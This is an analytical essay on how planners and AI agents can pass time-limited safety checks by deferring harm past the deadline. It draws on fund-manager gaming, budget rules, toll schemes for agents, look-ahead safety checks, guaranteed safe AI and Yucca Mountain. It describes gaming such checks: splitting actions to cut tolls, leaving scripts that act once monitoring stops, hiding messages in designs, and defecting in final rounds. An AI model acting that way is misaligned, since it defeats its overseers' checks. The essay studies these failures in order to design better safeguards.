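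Foster and Young also proved that a manager with no skill can match any sequence of above-market returns x₁, x₂, …, x_T with a probability of at least 1/(x₁x₂…x_T). The manager places one fair bet each year, which multiplies the fund by that year's x with probability 1/x and loses everything otherwise. The probability of beating the market by 10% a year for ten years this way is 1/1.1¹⁰, or 38.6%. Until a bet loses, the imitator's record is identical to that of a manager who really can beat the market, and the imitator doesn't need to know how the skilled manager does it.

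In a later version of the paper, Foster and Young examined four common reforms:

- A high water mark pays a bonus only when the fund passes its previous peak. The imitator's fund sets a new peak every year until it crashes, so the rule never bites.
- Postponing the bonus until the fund closes costs the imitator little. Starting from $100 million, with bonds yielding 5% and a fake 10% on top, the bonus after ten years is $43.3 million. Foster and Young call this the expected value, but by their own formula it is the payment if the fund survives. Multiplied by 38.6%, it comes to about $17 million, which is still a lot for a strategy that costs almost nothing to run, and the annual fees come on top.
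- Requiring managers to keep their own money in the fund leaves the ratio between the imitator's expected wealth and the skilled manager's the same as before. A manager may also be able to cancel out the stake with private trades.
- A penalty for losses deters both kinds of manager equally.

Any contract that keeps imitators out also keeps skilled managers out. Suppose a manager must deposit 10 as security, and ten years of skilled returns would multiply money by 2.59. A skilled manager could turn the 10 into 25.9 without any clients, so taking clients is worthwhile only if the fee exceeds 15.9. An imitator collects the fee with probability 38.6% and otherwise loses the deposit, so imitating is profitable on average if the fee exceeds 10 × 0.614/0.386, which is also 15.9.

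Foster and Young (2010), in *Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers*, gave precise bounds on how much of skilled managers' fees an imitator can capture. The amount stays large even when clients can claw back earlier bonuses, and no payment scheme can separate the two kinds of manager by their returns alone. Their solution is for clients to see the managers' positions and strategies as well. For a planner under a time-limited constraint, this means a clean record up to T is weak evidence about what follows, whatever reward scheme the designers use, so a checker has to read the plan. That may be hard. In their 2007 paper, Foster and Young describe designing a risk measure that managers can't get around with other contracts as extremely challenging.

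It is less clear how many real managers behave like Oz. Foster and Young cite a finding that many share-trading funds have returns like those from selling insurance against a market fall, but they note that this doesn't prove intent. In *The Performance of Hedge Fund Performance Fees*, Bendavid, Birru and Rossi found that over 22 years funds took about 50% of their investors' total gains as performance fees, although the average rate in their contracts was 20%. They attribute this partly to the one-sided contract, which pays managers for gains and doesn't charge them for losses, and partly to funds that closed after losing money. Neither cause requires managers to gamble deliberately on late losses, so the finding is better evidence that the incentive exists than that managers act on it.

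### The US budget window

Since the 1980s, Congress has worked under a time-limited constraint in reconciliation, a procedure for changing tax and spending law to fit the yearly budget plan. The Senate limits debate on a reconciliation bill to 20 hours, so the bill can pass with a simple majority, whereas opponents can block most other bills unless 60 senators vote to end debate. A reconciliation bill covers a fixed number of years, now usually ten, called the budget window.

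Committees soon began adding unrelated measures to these protected bills. In 1985 Senator Robert Byrd counted 122 of them in a single bill, and the Senate adopted his rule against such additions by 96 votes to 0, according to the Congressional Research Service's 2016 history, *The Budget Reconciliation Process*. Congress later extended the rule, then made it permanent in 1990.

One of its six tests, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Senate's Byrd Rule* (2025), rules out any provision that would raise net spending or cut revenue in a year after the window, unless other provisions in the same part of the bill make up for it in that year. Without this test, a bill could promise a benefit that starts in year 11 and appear to cost nothing, as the loan did at step 30. The test counts money when the Treasury pays it out, not when an agency signs a contract, so a contract signed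 in year 10 and paid in year 11 counts as a cost after the window.

The rule is enforced only if a senator invokes it, but it has usually held when one has. Waiving it takes 60 votes. By late 2016, senators had raised 70 objections under its various tests, and the chair had upheld 60 of them at least in part. The Senate had rejected 48 of 57 attempts to waive the rule.

A tax cut with an expiry date inside the window passes the test, because on paper it costs nothing afterwards. Many of the 2017 tax cuts were due to expire in 2025. That year Congress made them permanent, again through reconciliation. In *A Better Byrd Rule*, VerBruggen (2025) explains that the extension got past the test because its supporters measured its cost against "current policy", meaning the taxes people were then paying. The standard practice was to compare it with the law as written, under which the cuts were about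 to expire. VerBruggen says the supporters' method broke no written rule.

The measured cost of making a temporary tax cut permanent depends on what it is compared with. In an invented example, one law cuts taxes by 100 a year for eight years of a ten-year window, and a second law then makes the cut permanent.

| Law | Compared with | Cost within the window | Cost after the window |
|---|---|---|---|
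| First | taxes without the cut | 800 | 0 |
| Second | the law as written | 1,000 | 100 a year |
| Second | taxes people now pay | 0 | 0 |

The expiry lowers the first law's estimated cost, but the second law's cost is estimated as if the expiry had never existed. If Congress uses the first and third rows, no bill's estimate ever includes the cost from year 9 onwards.

The Hill's *CBO says tax piece of GOP megabill could violate Senate Byrd Rule* reports that the Congressional Budget Office estimated that the tax part of the 2025 bill would increase deficits after 2034, when the window ended, measured against the law as written. But the Senate Budget Committee, which is part of the body that the Byrd Rule restricts, determines the figures used to enforce the rule.

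A legislature isn't a single planner, and the people who wrote the expiry dates in 2017 didn't control the vote in 2025. The expiry dates did force a second vote, which could have gone the other way. The test also does little to limit costs inside the window. According to *Introduction to Budget “Reconciliation”*, from the Washington research institute CBPP, each of the first 14 reconciliation bills to become law reduced projected deficits, while most of those enacted between 2000 and when it was written increased them.

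### Pricing each action as an insurer would

The budget rule checks a total after somebody has written the bill, whereas an insurer charges for a risk when the customer takes it on. Chen (2026), in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes charging AI agents the way an insurer does. Every action with an outside effect, such as a payment, an email or a change to a live system, would carry a toll that the agent has to cover before it acts. The agent's private reasoning would carry no toll.

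The toll is the difference between two risk figures,

toll = ρ(L if the agent acts) − ρ(L if it takes the safe default),

where L is the loss at the end of a fixed period. The contract names the safe default in advance, so that nobody can pick a convenient one later. For sending an email it might be saving a draft, and for a trade it might be a simulated trade. The function ρ turns a spread of possible losses into one number and gives extra weight to bad outcomes. One version that Chen uses is (1/γ) log E[exp(γL)], where a larger γ means more caution. With γ = 0.05, a 10% chance of losing 100 scores about 55, although the average loss is only 10.

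The agent starts with a budget. If a cautious estimate of an action's toll fits within what is left, the action goes ahead and the budget shrinks. Otherwise the system blocks the action, substitutes the safe default or asks a person. Chen proves that if there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that the estimates are high enough in all the cases they cover, there is at least the same probability that the true tolls of the actions taken add up to no more than the starting budget.

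Under this scheme, Oz would incur a toll for the chance of a crash on the day he sold the contracts, and his good record over the next four years would earn him nothing. The toll is based on the position, as Foster and Young recommend. The scheme also lists legal commitments among the outside effects that count, so signing a loan would incur a toll, while a rule about the balance would not cover it.

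Chen also deals with splitting a large action into smaller ones. Suppose refunds of E in total carry a toll of E²/100. A single refund of 100 then carries a toll of 100. Ten refunds of 10 carry the same toll overall, because each is charged for the amount it adds to the toll on the running total. But if an agent can restart the total at zero for each refund, each carries a toll of 1, and the ten together carry a toll of 10. In Chen's scheme, a total can cover a single legal entity, type of action and rolling period of time, so an agent that spaces its refunds widely enough could get the lower toll. Chen acknowledges this and leaves it to whoever draws up the contract to link related accounts and sessions.

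The deadline problem comes from how L is defined. Chen fixes a finite period and measures the loss at its end. "Time-consistent" in the title means that risk figures at different dates within that period agree, so a plan that is certain to look riskier than another tomorrow can't look safer today. Time consistency doesn't extend the period. A loan due at step 31 has no toll if the period ends at step 30 and L counts only money already lost. Chen also proves that, under stated conditions, an irreversible action with a possible extra loss has a toll above zero, but L must include that loss too.

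The paper is theoretical, with sketched proofs, and leaves experiments to a companion paper. Chen doesn't claim that tolls make an agent safer overall, and points out that an agent with no safer way to do its job may stop doing it. The estimates are another weak point, because the usual statistical methods for checking them assume that the cases an agent meets resemble those used for calibration. An agent that chooses its actions after seeing the tolls breaks that assumption, just as the planner did when it picked the guarantee with the most mistaken estimate. Chen recommends methods that keep adjusting as results come in.

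Whoever writes the contract could define L to include the value of every debt outstanding at T, so that the loan would incur a penalty when the agent signs it. But estimates of these debts can be adjusted only when results come in, and a promise due at step 31 has no result until then. By that time, the agent may have signed many more promises on the same terms.

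## How far ahead a check must look

At step 30, the planner that borrowed 100 and spent it still has 20 units in the bank, and nothing has gone wrong yet. But it needs another 434 within one step and has no way to get them. A check that recognised this would catch the harm before it happened. How far ahead the check must look depends on how long a harm can take to happen after it becomes unavoidable.

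### States with no way out

An irrecoverable state is one in which harm has not yet happened but no later action can prevent it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) defines this formally for agents that learn by trial and error. An engineer lists the states that count as violations, such as a robot lying on the floor. A state is irrecoverable if it isn't on the list but every possible sequence of actions from it leads to a listed state. The engineer doesn't have to identify the irrecoverable states, a task that would require fully understanding how the world responds to each action.

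Their example is a car approaching a pedestrian. Suppose instead that the car is approaching a wall 39 metres away at 20 metres per second, and that its brakes slow it by 5 metres per second every second. Stopping takes 4 seconds and 40 metres, so the car is already a metre too close to stop in time. If the driver brakes at once, the car covers 30 metres in the first 2 seconds and is still 9 metres short of the wall, so a 2-second check passes. A 4-second check fails because the car hits the wall after about 3.4 seconds, still moving at about 3 metres per second.

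Other fields have their own names for this. In viability theory, a branch of mathematics about systems that must stay within limits, the viability kernel is the set of states from which a system can avoid harm forever. In robotics, Thierry Fraichard and Hajime Asama wrote about inevitable collision states, in which a robot hasn't hit anything but will, whatever it does. The bibliography of *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* (2022) lists later papers that apply their idea to emergency braking in motorcycle-car crashes and at road junctions.

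A planner can defer harm by entering an irrecoverable state before the deadline T, so that the harm happens afterwards. If the constraint counted irrecoverable states as harm, the car would violate it at the start, and the borrower would violate it when it spent the money.

Whether a state is recoverable depends on whose actions count, though. An owner who knows the sealant is perishing could reseal the roof in month 29, so for that owner the state is recoverable. If the builder has left and the owner doesn't know, the leak is almost certain. When a planner stops at T, the safer test is what happens if nobody intervenes.

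A planner that keeps running doesn't need an irrecoverable state, because it can simply do the harm at step T + 1.

### What a longer check rules out

Say that a state passes a T-step check if some sequence of actions avoids harm for the next T steps. A state that passes a 31-step check also passes a 30-step one, so the set of passing states can only shrink as T grows. States from which harm is avoidable for ever pass every check, so they always remain in the set. For the car at 20 metres per second, the set shrinks like this:

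| Length of check | Distance to the wall needed to pass | Irrecoverable distances that still pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 17.5 m | 17.5 to 40 m |
| 2 seconds | 30 m | 30 to 40 m |
| 3 seconds | 37.5 m | 37.5 to 40 m |
| 4 seconds | 40 m | none |

A car that stops just as it touches the wall counts as safe here. For a check that looks T seconds ahead, the gap is 2.5 × (4 − T)² metres, so the first seconds of the check remove most of the dangerous distances. Extending the check beyond 4 seconds doesn't rule out any more of them.

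In a world with finitely many states, a program can find the safe set without simulating every future. It starts with all the harmless states, deletes any from which every action leads outside the set, and repeats this on the states that remain. After n rounds, the remaining states are those that pass an n-step check. When a round deletes nothing, the remaining states are safe for ever.

*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026) uses a calculation of this kind. The paper starts from AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton's suggestion that machines should care about people as a mother cares about her child. In its toy world, an agent earns reward for its own work but must also bring water within two steps to anyone who asks. Sometimes the water is poisoned, and replacing it takes a step. If the water is poisoned and two steps remain, an agent that spends the first on its own work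 has hurt nobody yet, but it must then either serve poison or leave the person thirsty.

Balogh compared two rules across 162 starting situations, 72 in the water world and 90 in a speech world. A rule that considered only the immediate harm of each action led to 18 avoidable harms, all from the situation just described. A rule that also considered what could follow led to none. The first rule earned the agent an average reward of 35.52, compared with 22.73 for the second, so the agent stood to gain from the shorter check. In the speech world the two rules gave the same results, because no harmless-looking action there removed the chance to respond safely.

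### Bounded delay

Thomas and colleagues assume that harm follows any irrecoverable state within some number of steps, H*, whatever the agent does. Under this assumption, called bounded delay, a check of H* steps is as good as an endless one. If an agent can find H* harmless steps from a state, that state cannot be irrecoverable, because every sequence of actions from an irrecoverable state leads to harm within H* steps. The agent can therefore avoid harm from there forever. To be sure that a check is long enough, a designer has to know H* or a number at least as large. For a car that never exceeds 20 metres per second, H* is 4 seconds.

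The agent has to apply this check to the state each action would lead to, and take only an action whose resulting state passes. A safe state always has at least one such action. Planning H* steps from the present state is one step too few, because the plan covers only H* − 1 steps after the next state.

Thomas and colleagues build the idea into a penalty. In their model, an agent that reaches a violation stays there and loses C at every later step. Its ordinary reward lies between r_min and r_max per step, and γ is the discount factor. An action that leads to an irrecoverable state can earn at most r_max for H* steps before the losses begin, whereas a safe action can earn at least r_min for ever. The safe action always scores higher if

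C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H* − r_max.

With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, C must exceed about 0.11 if H* is 10, about 1.7 if H* is 100, and about 23,000 if H* is 1,000. The impact penalties discussed earlier faded as the delay grew, but a designer who knows the longest possible delay can set a penalty large enough to offset the discounting.

The result also holds for an agent with an imperfect model if, for each action, the model gives a set of possible next states that always includes the true one, and the agent judges the action by the worst state in the set. Then, if some action still scores at least as much as earning r_min forever, the agent's top-rated action is safe. In unfamiliar situations, the set may have to be so large that no action scores that well, and then the guarantee doesn't apply. The proof also assumes that the result of each action is deterministic.

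The theorem doesn't cover the program that Thomas and colleagues ran on simulated robots, including the one-legged hopper, because the program doesn't meet these conditions. It looked 10 steps ahead without knowing H*, and it averaged the predictions of several learned models instead of assuming the worst, which seemed to discourage exploration. Still, it had fewer safety violations than several competing methods while earning comparable rewards, which is encouraging evidence for looking ahead.

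Whether H* exists depends on the world. In a deterministic world with N harmless states, H* is at most N. A run of N harmless steps makes N + 1 visits to harmless states, so it must visit some state twice, and the agent could repeat the loop between those visits forever.

In a related method called bounded model checking, engineers search all runs of a chip or program up to k steps long for one that ends in an error. A completeness threshold is a value of k large enough that a design with no error within k steps has none at all. One such threshold is the number of steps it takes to reach the most distant reachable state by the shortest route, since any reachable error is no further away. The threshold can be large even for a simple design. A program that counts up from 0 and fails at 1,000 passes every check of fewer than 1,000 steps. A program with 20 bits of memory has up to 1,048,576 states,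 and each further bit doubles that number, so a computer may be unable to search as far as the threshold.

If the number of states is infinite, there may be no H*. A car at 200 metres per second needs 40 seconds to stop, and if cars have no top speed, no single look-ahead is long enough for all of them. In the roof example, the sustainable rate is 1 unit of moisture a step. At a rate of 1.01, moisture crosses the harmful level at step 460, and at 1.001 it crosses at step 688. The delay grows without limit as the rate approaches 1.

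### Fixed deadlines and rolling windows

If a planner takes its last action at step A, a fixed constraint has to run to at least A + H*. Suppose software drives a car for 30 seconds and then hands over to a person. If the constraint ends at second 30, the software can hand over the car when it is 39 metres from a wall and travelling at 20 metres per second. If the constraint runs to second 34, that handover violates it, because even a driver who brakes immediately will hit the wall within those four extra seconds.

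The extra seconds help only if the software is not driving during them. If it drives until second 34, it can put the car in the same position then, so the designer has only moved the gap later.

The deadline also assumes that a competent driver takes over. If the car is 200 metres from the wall at the handover and nobody takes the wheel, it may continue at full speed and crash 10 seconds later. A driver could have braked in time, but nobody did, and the car passes a check that runs to second 34 because the crash happens after that. When nobody will act, the longest possible delay between handover and crash depends on the length of the road rather than the strength of the brakes, so the deadline has to be later.

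A rolling window has no fixed end date because it always covers the next w seconds. But a window shorter than H* detects the danger too late. Suppose the car drives at a steady 20 metres per second and brakes only when waiting any longer would fail the check. With a 2-second window, it starts to brake 30 metres from the wall and hits it at 10 metres per second. With a 1-second window it hits at 15, with a 3-second window at 5, and with a 4-second window it stops in time. The chess programs that gave up a rook to postpone the loss of a bishop also used a rolling window that was too short.

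Supporters of guaranteed safe AI, the framework that combines a specification, a world model and a verifier, regard the length of the verified period as adjustable. Andrew Dickson had written in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that guarantees would at best cover short periods. The reply, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, accepts that nobody yet knows how long a period a verifier can cover, but argues that short guarantees could still be very useful. It repeats the original position paper's proposal to run a system for a limited time, then shut it down or switch it to a safe mode unless the verifier has approved another run.

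A shorter run takes less time to verify but leaves less time to verify the next one. Suppose a proof for a run of d days takes 1 day of preparation plus d²/20 days of computing. The verifier keeps up only if 1 + d²/20 ≤ d, which holds for runs of about 1.1 to 18.9 days. Harm that takes 30 days to arrive would come after the end of any run the verifier can keep up with.

The reply offers a better answer, the black-box simplex architecture. An advanced controller runs the system while a simple backup controller stands by. The verifier checks that the backup could still return the system to safety after the next couple of steps, and if it couldn't, the backup takes over immediately. This means the verifier doesn't have to prove that the advanced controller is always safe. In the car, the backup is full braking, which works whenever the distance to the wall is at least v²/10, where v is the speed.

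The check needs to look only a step or two ahead because the v²/10 rule already accounts for what the brakes can do over the whole stop. The rule is a horizon-free certificate, a condition that covers every later step without the check having to simulate them. Once a proof shows that one step of braking preserves the condition, continued braking keeps it true. This approach requires a dependable backup action like braking, and a planner has no comparable way to unsend an email or cancel a loan it has already spent.

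### The price of a longer check

A check that looks further ahead needs predictions that stay accurate for longer. The table gives the chance that a world model fails before the end of the period checked, assuming the same small chance of failure at every step.

| Length of check | 0.1% chance of failure per step | 0.01% chance of failure per step |
|---|---|---|
| 30 steps | 3% | 0.3% |
| 100 steps | 9.5% | 1% |
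| 1,000 steps | 63% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 steps | nearly 100% | 63% |

To keep the total chance of failure below 5%, a designer with the less reliable model can check no more than 51 steps ahead. That is just enough for the planner in the earlier example, which no longer deferred once T reached 45 because of the delay penalty. With a model ten times as reliable, the designer can check 512 steps ahead.

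Real errors often grow faster than this, because each prediction becomes the input for the next. Suppose the car's brakes slow it by 5 metres per second every second in the model, but by only 4.5 in reality. The predicted position is wrong by 25 centimetres after 1 second and by 4 metres after 4 seconds. A car that begins to brake 40 metres from the wall, the stopping distance the model predicts, hits the wall at about 6 metres per second.

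A designer can allow for such errors by using a vaguer model. If the model gives only a range of 4.5 to 5.5 for the braking figure, the check requires 44.4 metres, which is enough for any value in that range. But it then rejects a car at 42 metres whose brakes are good enough. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* defends this kind of model, arguing that a prediction can be true without being exact. Its example is a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50. The looseness still builds up over a long check. The reply also concedes that the method suits well-understood systems, such as electricity grids and supply chains, better than chaotic ones or those that depend on what individual people do.

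Another way to economise on prediction is to show that new situations are no different, in any way that matters, from those already checked. Balogh worked this out for a growing number of people. In the water world, 27 values cover every type of situation and action, such as giving poisoned water with one step left. A designer who has certified them with two people present can use them with any number, provided that each type

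- causes the same immediate harm in every version of the world
- leads to the same sets of options afterwards

and provided that the same sets of options turn up in every version. Balogh checked the certified values in worlds with up to 128 people, 144,646 combinations of situation and action in all, and found no unsafe action that they allowed.

The certificate fails when the larger world contains something the 27 types leave out. If two people ask for water at once and two steps remain, an agent that spends a step on its own work can no longer serve both, although the same delay is harmless when only one person asks. In this version with four people, the old values allowed 96 unsafe combinations. They also fail when water is limited, because giving one dose to the wrong person may leave none for the person who asked.

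The theorem covers more people but not more time, and it relies on the agent correctly modeling what each action leads to. A limited supply is also a common reason a short check misleads. If a tank lasts 40 steps, a 30-step check ends before the water runs out.

However, a check that runs to step 1,000 includes the check to step 30, so bad forecasts for later steps don't weaken the assurance about the early ones. Growing uncertainty may justify a looser limit for the distant future, but it's a weak reason to have no limit. American regulators faced this question when they planned a nuclear waste dump.

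### Yucca Mountain

In 1987 Congress chose Yucca Mountain, about 100 miles northwest of Las Vegas, as the only site the Department of Energy could study for burying the country's spent nuclear fuel. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, described the department's plan in its ruling on the dispute that followed, *Nuclear Energy Institute, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2004). The department planned to put up to 70,000 metric tons of waste in tunnels 1,000 feet below the surface. Metal packages under drip shields would keep water away from the waste. After the packages failed, the rock would slow and dilute whatever escaped. The department would seal the tunnels decades or centuries after the first burial.

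In 1992, Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set safety limits "based upon and consistent with" the findings of the National Academy of Sciences. The Academy reported in 1995 that it saw no scientific basis for ending the limits after 10,000 years, the period in the EPA's general rules for nuclear waste. People might not face the greatest risk until tens or hundreds of thousands of years after burial, or even later. The Academy thought scientists could assess most of the site's physical and geological behaviour for about a million years, and it recommended testing compliance at the time of greatest risk.

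The EPA kept the 10,000-year period anyway. Its 2001 rule limited the dose from the waste during that time to 15 millirem a year for a hypothetical person living near the site whose habits would bring relatively high exposure. (The average American receives about 300 millirem a year from natural sources.) For the period after that, the department had to calculate and publish the peak dose, but no limit applied to it. The Congressional Research Service's *EPA's Final Health and Safety Standard for Yucca Mountain* notes that the department had projected releases to peak after about 400,000 years, 40 times as long as the limit lasted.

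The waste would clearly stay hazardous long after the 10,000-year limit expired. Neptunium-237, one of the materials due for burial, has a half-life of more than two million years, so less than 0.4% of it would decay in that time. The EPA's main argument was that computer models couldn't make projections reliable enough for regulation that far ahead. It also argued that it used 10,000 years for other long-lived hazardous waste, that many other countries used the same period for nuclear waste, and that a shorter period put more emphasis on things people can control, such as the repository's design. The Department of Energy, which would have to comply, called a significantly longer period "unprecedented, unworkable, and probably unimplementable".

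These documents contain no evidence that the engineers aimed for a peak after the deadline. Harm deferred to escape a deadline tends to land just beyond it, so a peak 390,000 years later looks much more like the result of neglecting the later period than of pushing harm into it. Still, the rule would have treated a package that failed in year 10,001 the same as one that never failed. The EPA later wrote that package failure was the main influence on the timing and size of the peak dose. It added that general corrosion of the barriers mattered less in the first 10,000 years but was certain to occur and became a significant cause of failure later.

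Nevada and several environmental groups sued, and the EPA questioned whether they had suffered an injury that allowed them to sue. One member of the groups lived and worked 18 miles from the site. The D.C. Circuit accepted that the waste might not reach his community for thousands of years, but held that the plan to bury it near his home was itself enough harm. In deciding who could sue, the court therefore dated the harm from the burial instead of from the leak.

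On 9 July 2004 the court struck down the 10,000-year limit. The EPA had argued that its rule agreed with the Academy because the department still had to calculate the peak dose. The court replied that calculating the peak dose without limiting it didn't meet the Academy's recommendation, which was about compliance. The decision rested on the wording of the 1992 law, so it isn't a general precedent against safety limits that expire. The judges said the case might have been very different if the EPA had started from the Academy's advice and adjusted it for policy reasons, and they didn't decide whether a 10,000-year limit was unreasonable in itself.

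EPA's *Public Health and Environmental Radiation Protection Standards for Yucca Mountain, Nevada* (2008) replaced the rule. The limit stays at 15 millirem a year for the first 10,000 years and then rises to 100 millirem a year until a million years after burial. In 2005 the agency had proposed 350 millirem for the later period, based on the difference in natural radiation between the valley next to the site and the state of Colorado. The agency still thought that uncertainty grew with time, but it now used this as a reason to loosen the limit instead of ending it.

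The agency also changed how the department had to summarise its projections. A simulation of the site produces many possible futures, each with its own dose. The 2005 proposal would have compared the limit for the later period with the median, or middle, dose, so that a few extreme results didn't dominate. The final rule uses the mean. If 60 of 100 simulated futures give a dose of 10 millirem and the other 40 give 500, the median is 10, which passes easily, but the mean is 206, more than twice the final limit. A planner judged by the median could accept a disaster in up to 49 of 100 futures.

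The new rule still has a deadline. The EPA set it at a million years because the Academy had judged that the site's geology would remain stable for about that long, so the limit now ends at roughly the same time as the model. The department's projected peak, at 400,000 years, falls within that period.

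## Which kinds of plan make deferral easy or hard

How easily a planner can defer harm depends largely on its plan class, the set of plans it may choose from, described by what they can do to the world. A robot arm that stacks boxes can do little damage that takes more than a few seconds to appear, so a one-minute check may be enough. The limit for Yucca Mountain had to run for a million years because nuclear waste stays dangerous for so long.

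### The features that matter

The longer an effect can take to appear, the longer a check has to last. If a robot arm drops a box, the box lands within a second. If a plumber joins two unsuitable metals inside a wall, the joint may corrode for ten years before it leaks. The delay is bounded in both cases, but only the robot's designer can practically run a check long enough to cover it.

In some systems, the effects of a disturbance fade. A lorry that blocks a junction at nine in the morning causes a queue, but by midnight the traffic is the same as if the lorry had never stopped, so small delays can't add up from one day to the next. But a sealed tank keeps all the pollutant added to it, so the excess factor (the ratio of the highest rate a check will pass to the permanently safe rate) has no limit.

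A robot arm bolted to the floor has nothing to leave running when it stops at the deadline T. An agent with a company email account can hire a contractor, schedule a program or start a successor agent, any of which may act a year later.

Safety after T may also need upkeep that the planner will no longer provide. Suppose a planner has to keep a building site dry. A pump costs 2 to install and 1 a day to run, while a drain that needs no upkeep costs 50. If the job and the constraint both end on day 30, the pump costs 32 in total and the planner chooses it. On day 31 nobody refuels the pump, and the site floods. The planner set no trigger and hid nothing, and the site was dry at every daily inspection.

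The pump's delay cost rises by 1 with each day added to T, so the drain is cheaper once T passes 48. Setting a timer has a flat delay cost, so extending T does not make it less attractive.

The more plans a planner can compare, the more likely it is to find one that defers harm past the deadline. Suppose one plan in a million does harm after the deadline and scores higher than every harmless plan. A planner that compares ten plans has a 0.001% chance of finding such a plan, while one that compares ten million has a chance of more than 99.99%. People can also check every plan in a small set. For example, five parts can be placed in ten marked positions in 30,240 ways, and a program can test them all.

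Deferral is also easier when the planner knows T and can react as it nears. The simulated hopping robot learned its final dive only when it could see the time remaining. In Affonso's tests of language models, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped cooperating altogether in the last round of games whose length they knew. But a planner can defer harm without knowing the date. If training always penalises leaks in the first twelve months and never later ones, it will favour methods that leak in month 30, even if the trained system doesn't know about the twelve-month cutoff.

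Deferral is harder when the planner must leave the world in a state that people can easily reverse, because they can then undo most of the harm they discover after the deadline. It is easier when the check can't observe some variables, such as the condition of a pipe inside a wall, because harm can build up there unnoticed.

### Seven plan classes

The table rates some common kinds of work by the feature that seems to decide each case. An asterisk marks a rating inferred only from the features above.

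| Plan class | Deferring harm is | Deciding feature |
|---|---|---|
| Moving parts in a closed robot cell | hard* | Effects appear within seconds |
| Planning routes for vans | hard* | Traffic forgets a disturbance within a day |
| Drug dosing | hard for drugs that clear quickly, easy for those that clear slowly* | How fast the body removes the drug |
| Installing solar panels | moderately easy* | The robots do few kinds of thing, but a bad fixing can take years to leak |
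| Deploying software | easy | Programs keep running after the planner stops |
| Trading | easy | Contracts can fall due after T |
| Engineering designs that others build | easy* | Other people carry out the plan after T |

Documented cases support the ratings for software and trading. In software, agents have left background scripts running with no stopping condition. In trading, Foster and Young proved that an unskilled fund manager can match a skilled one's record until a hidden bet loses.

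Suppose a seven-day check tests whether the level of a drug in the blood stays below the point where it harms the patient. If the body removes half of the drug every 6 hours, the level settles within about two days, so the check passes only doses that are safe indefinitely. If removing half takes 30 days, the check passes a daily dose 6.7 times the highest one that is safe indefinitely, and the level crosses the limit on day 8.

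The ratings describe the ordinary version of each job, and some versions make deferral easier. A route planner that sends heavy lorries over a weak bridge every night could cause the bridge to crack after T. A closed robot cell that handles batteries could damage one that then leaves the cell and catches fire in a warehouse months later.

Designs are probably the hardest kind of plan to protect. A planner may finish designing a bridge in an hour, while the harm comes from the bridge that people complete five years later. davidad has also suggested that a malicious system could hide harmful messages in irrelevant details of an engineering design and then prove that the design meets its specification. He expects a training method that penalises complicated descriptions to reduce this risk to an acceptable level, and has said he would like to fund an experiment on it. Collman wasn't persuaded,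 partly because a system can also manipulate people by leaving information out.

### Short tasks with renewed approval

Designers who can't change the work can divide it into short tasks and make the planner get approval before each one. In davidad's Open Agency Architecture, human operators review the top-level agents every few days. The narrower agents that do most of the work have much tighter time limits, and the top-level model decides automatically whether to redeploy them. A commenter on davidad's shutdown timer suggested a similar rule, in which an agent pauses by default after a set number of seconds and people then decide whether it continues. They could shorten the interval as agents became more dangerous.

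Frequent reviews give people more chances to find a harm before it happens. Suppose a hidden fault takes 30 days to cause damage and each review has a 10% chance of finding it. Daily reviews would catch it 96% of the time if each were an independent attempt, compared with 10% for one review a month. But the reviews may not be independent. If the vase stands behind a closed door that no reviewer opens, thirty reviews are no more useful than one.

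Short tasks also limit how much a planner can prepare in one run, but some deferrals, such as scheduling a program, need hardly any preparation.

davidad agreed with the commenter on one condition: the pause has to stop training from passing reward back from the agent that continues to the agent that existed before the pause. Otherwise, a series of one-day agents could learn the same long plans as a single agent that runs for a month, with each day's agent earning credit for what it sets up for the next.

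### A deadline the planner can't predict

Suppose a planner gains a reward of 1 from a shortcut but receives a penalty of 10 if the resulting harm occurs while the constraint is in force. If the planner's model specifies that the constraint ends after step 100, the planner delays the harm until step 101 and avoids the penalty, however large it is.

Now suppose the constraint ends at random, with a 1% chance at each step, so that it still lasts 100 steps on average. Harm that is 101 steps away has a 36% chance (0.99¹⁰¹) of arriving while the constraint is in force, so the expected penalty is 3.6 and the planner does better without the shortcut. The shortcut is worth taking only if the harm is at least 230 steps away. With a penalty of 100, the harm must be at least 459 steps away. The size of the penalty therefore matters under a random deadline, though it doesn't under a known one.

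These are the same numbers as for the impact penalty with γ = 0.99, because a constant chance of ending works like a discount. *Deterministic control of randomly-terminated processes* (2013) shows that a control problem with a random end can always be restated as a discounted problem with no end. The end comes after about 1/(1 − γ) steps on average, and *Information-Theoretic Methods for Planning and Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2016) describes this as an effective horizon beyond which costs become negligible. An unpredictable deadline therefore lengthens the delay a planner needs to defer harm. This works well where the planner gives up a lot by waiting or effects can't lie dormant for long, and poorly against a timer that can be set for any date.

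The equivalence also assumes that the planner's actions don't affect when the end comes. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) warns that a fixed discount factor may not accurately describe cases where they do. If a constraint ends when an auditor signs off on the job, a planner preparing a harm that would occur after sign-off gains from getting the signature early.

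The planner doesn't need to predict the deadline if something it leaves behind can detect when the deadline has passed. A program could check every hour whether the monitoring service is still running and do damage only once the service has stopped. It would do no damage while the constraint applies, whether that lasts a week or a decade. An unpredictable deadline therefore prevents deferral only if neither the planner nor anything it starts can observe it passing.

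Withholding the deadline from a planner isn't enough to prevent deferral if the deadline never changes. Pardo and colleagues note that when the time limit is always the same, an agent can work out the time remaining from the time elapsed, which it can measure itself. Designers also have to vary the time limit from run to run.

*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) reports seven tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma in which small models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic played against each other and against standard strategies. After each round, the match had a 10%, 25% or 75% chance of ending, depending on the tournament, and the players knew this chance.

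The payoffs were the same as in Affonso's games. Against an opponent that never forgives a defection, a player who always cooperates expects 12 points if the game has a 25% chance of ending after each round, and one who always defects expects 8. If the chance is 75%, cooperating brings 4 points and defecting brings 5.3. So a random ending gives a selfish player a reason to cooperate only when the game is likely enough to continue.

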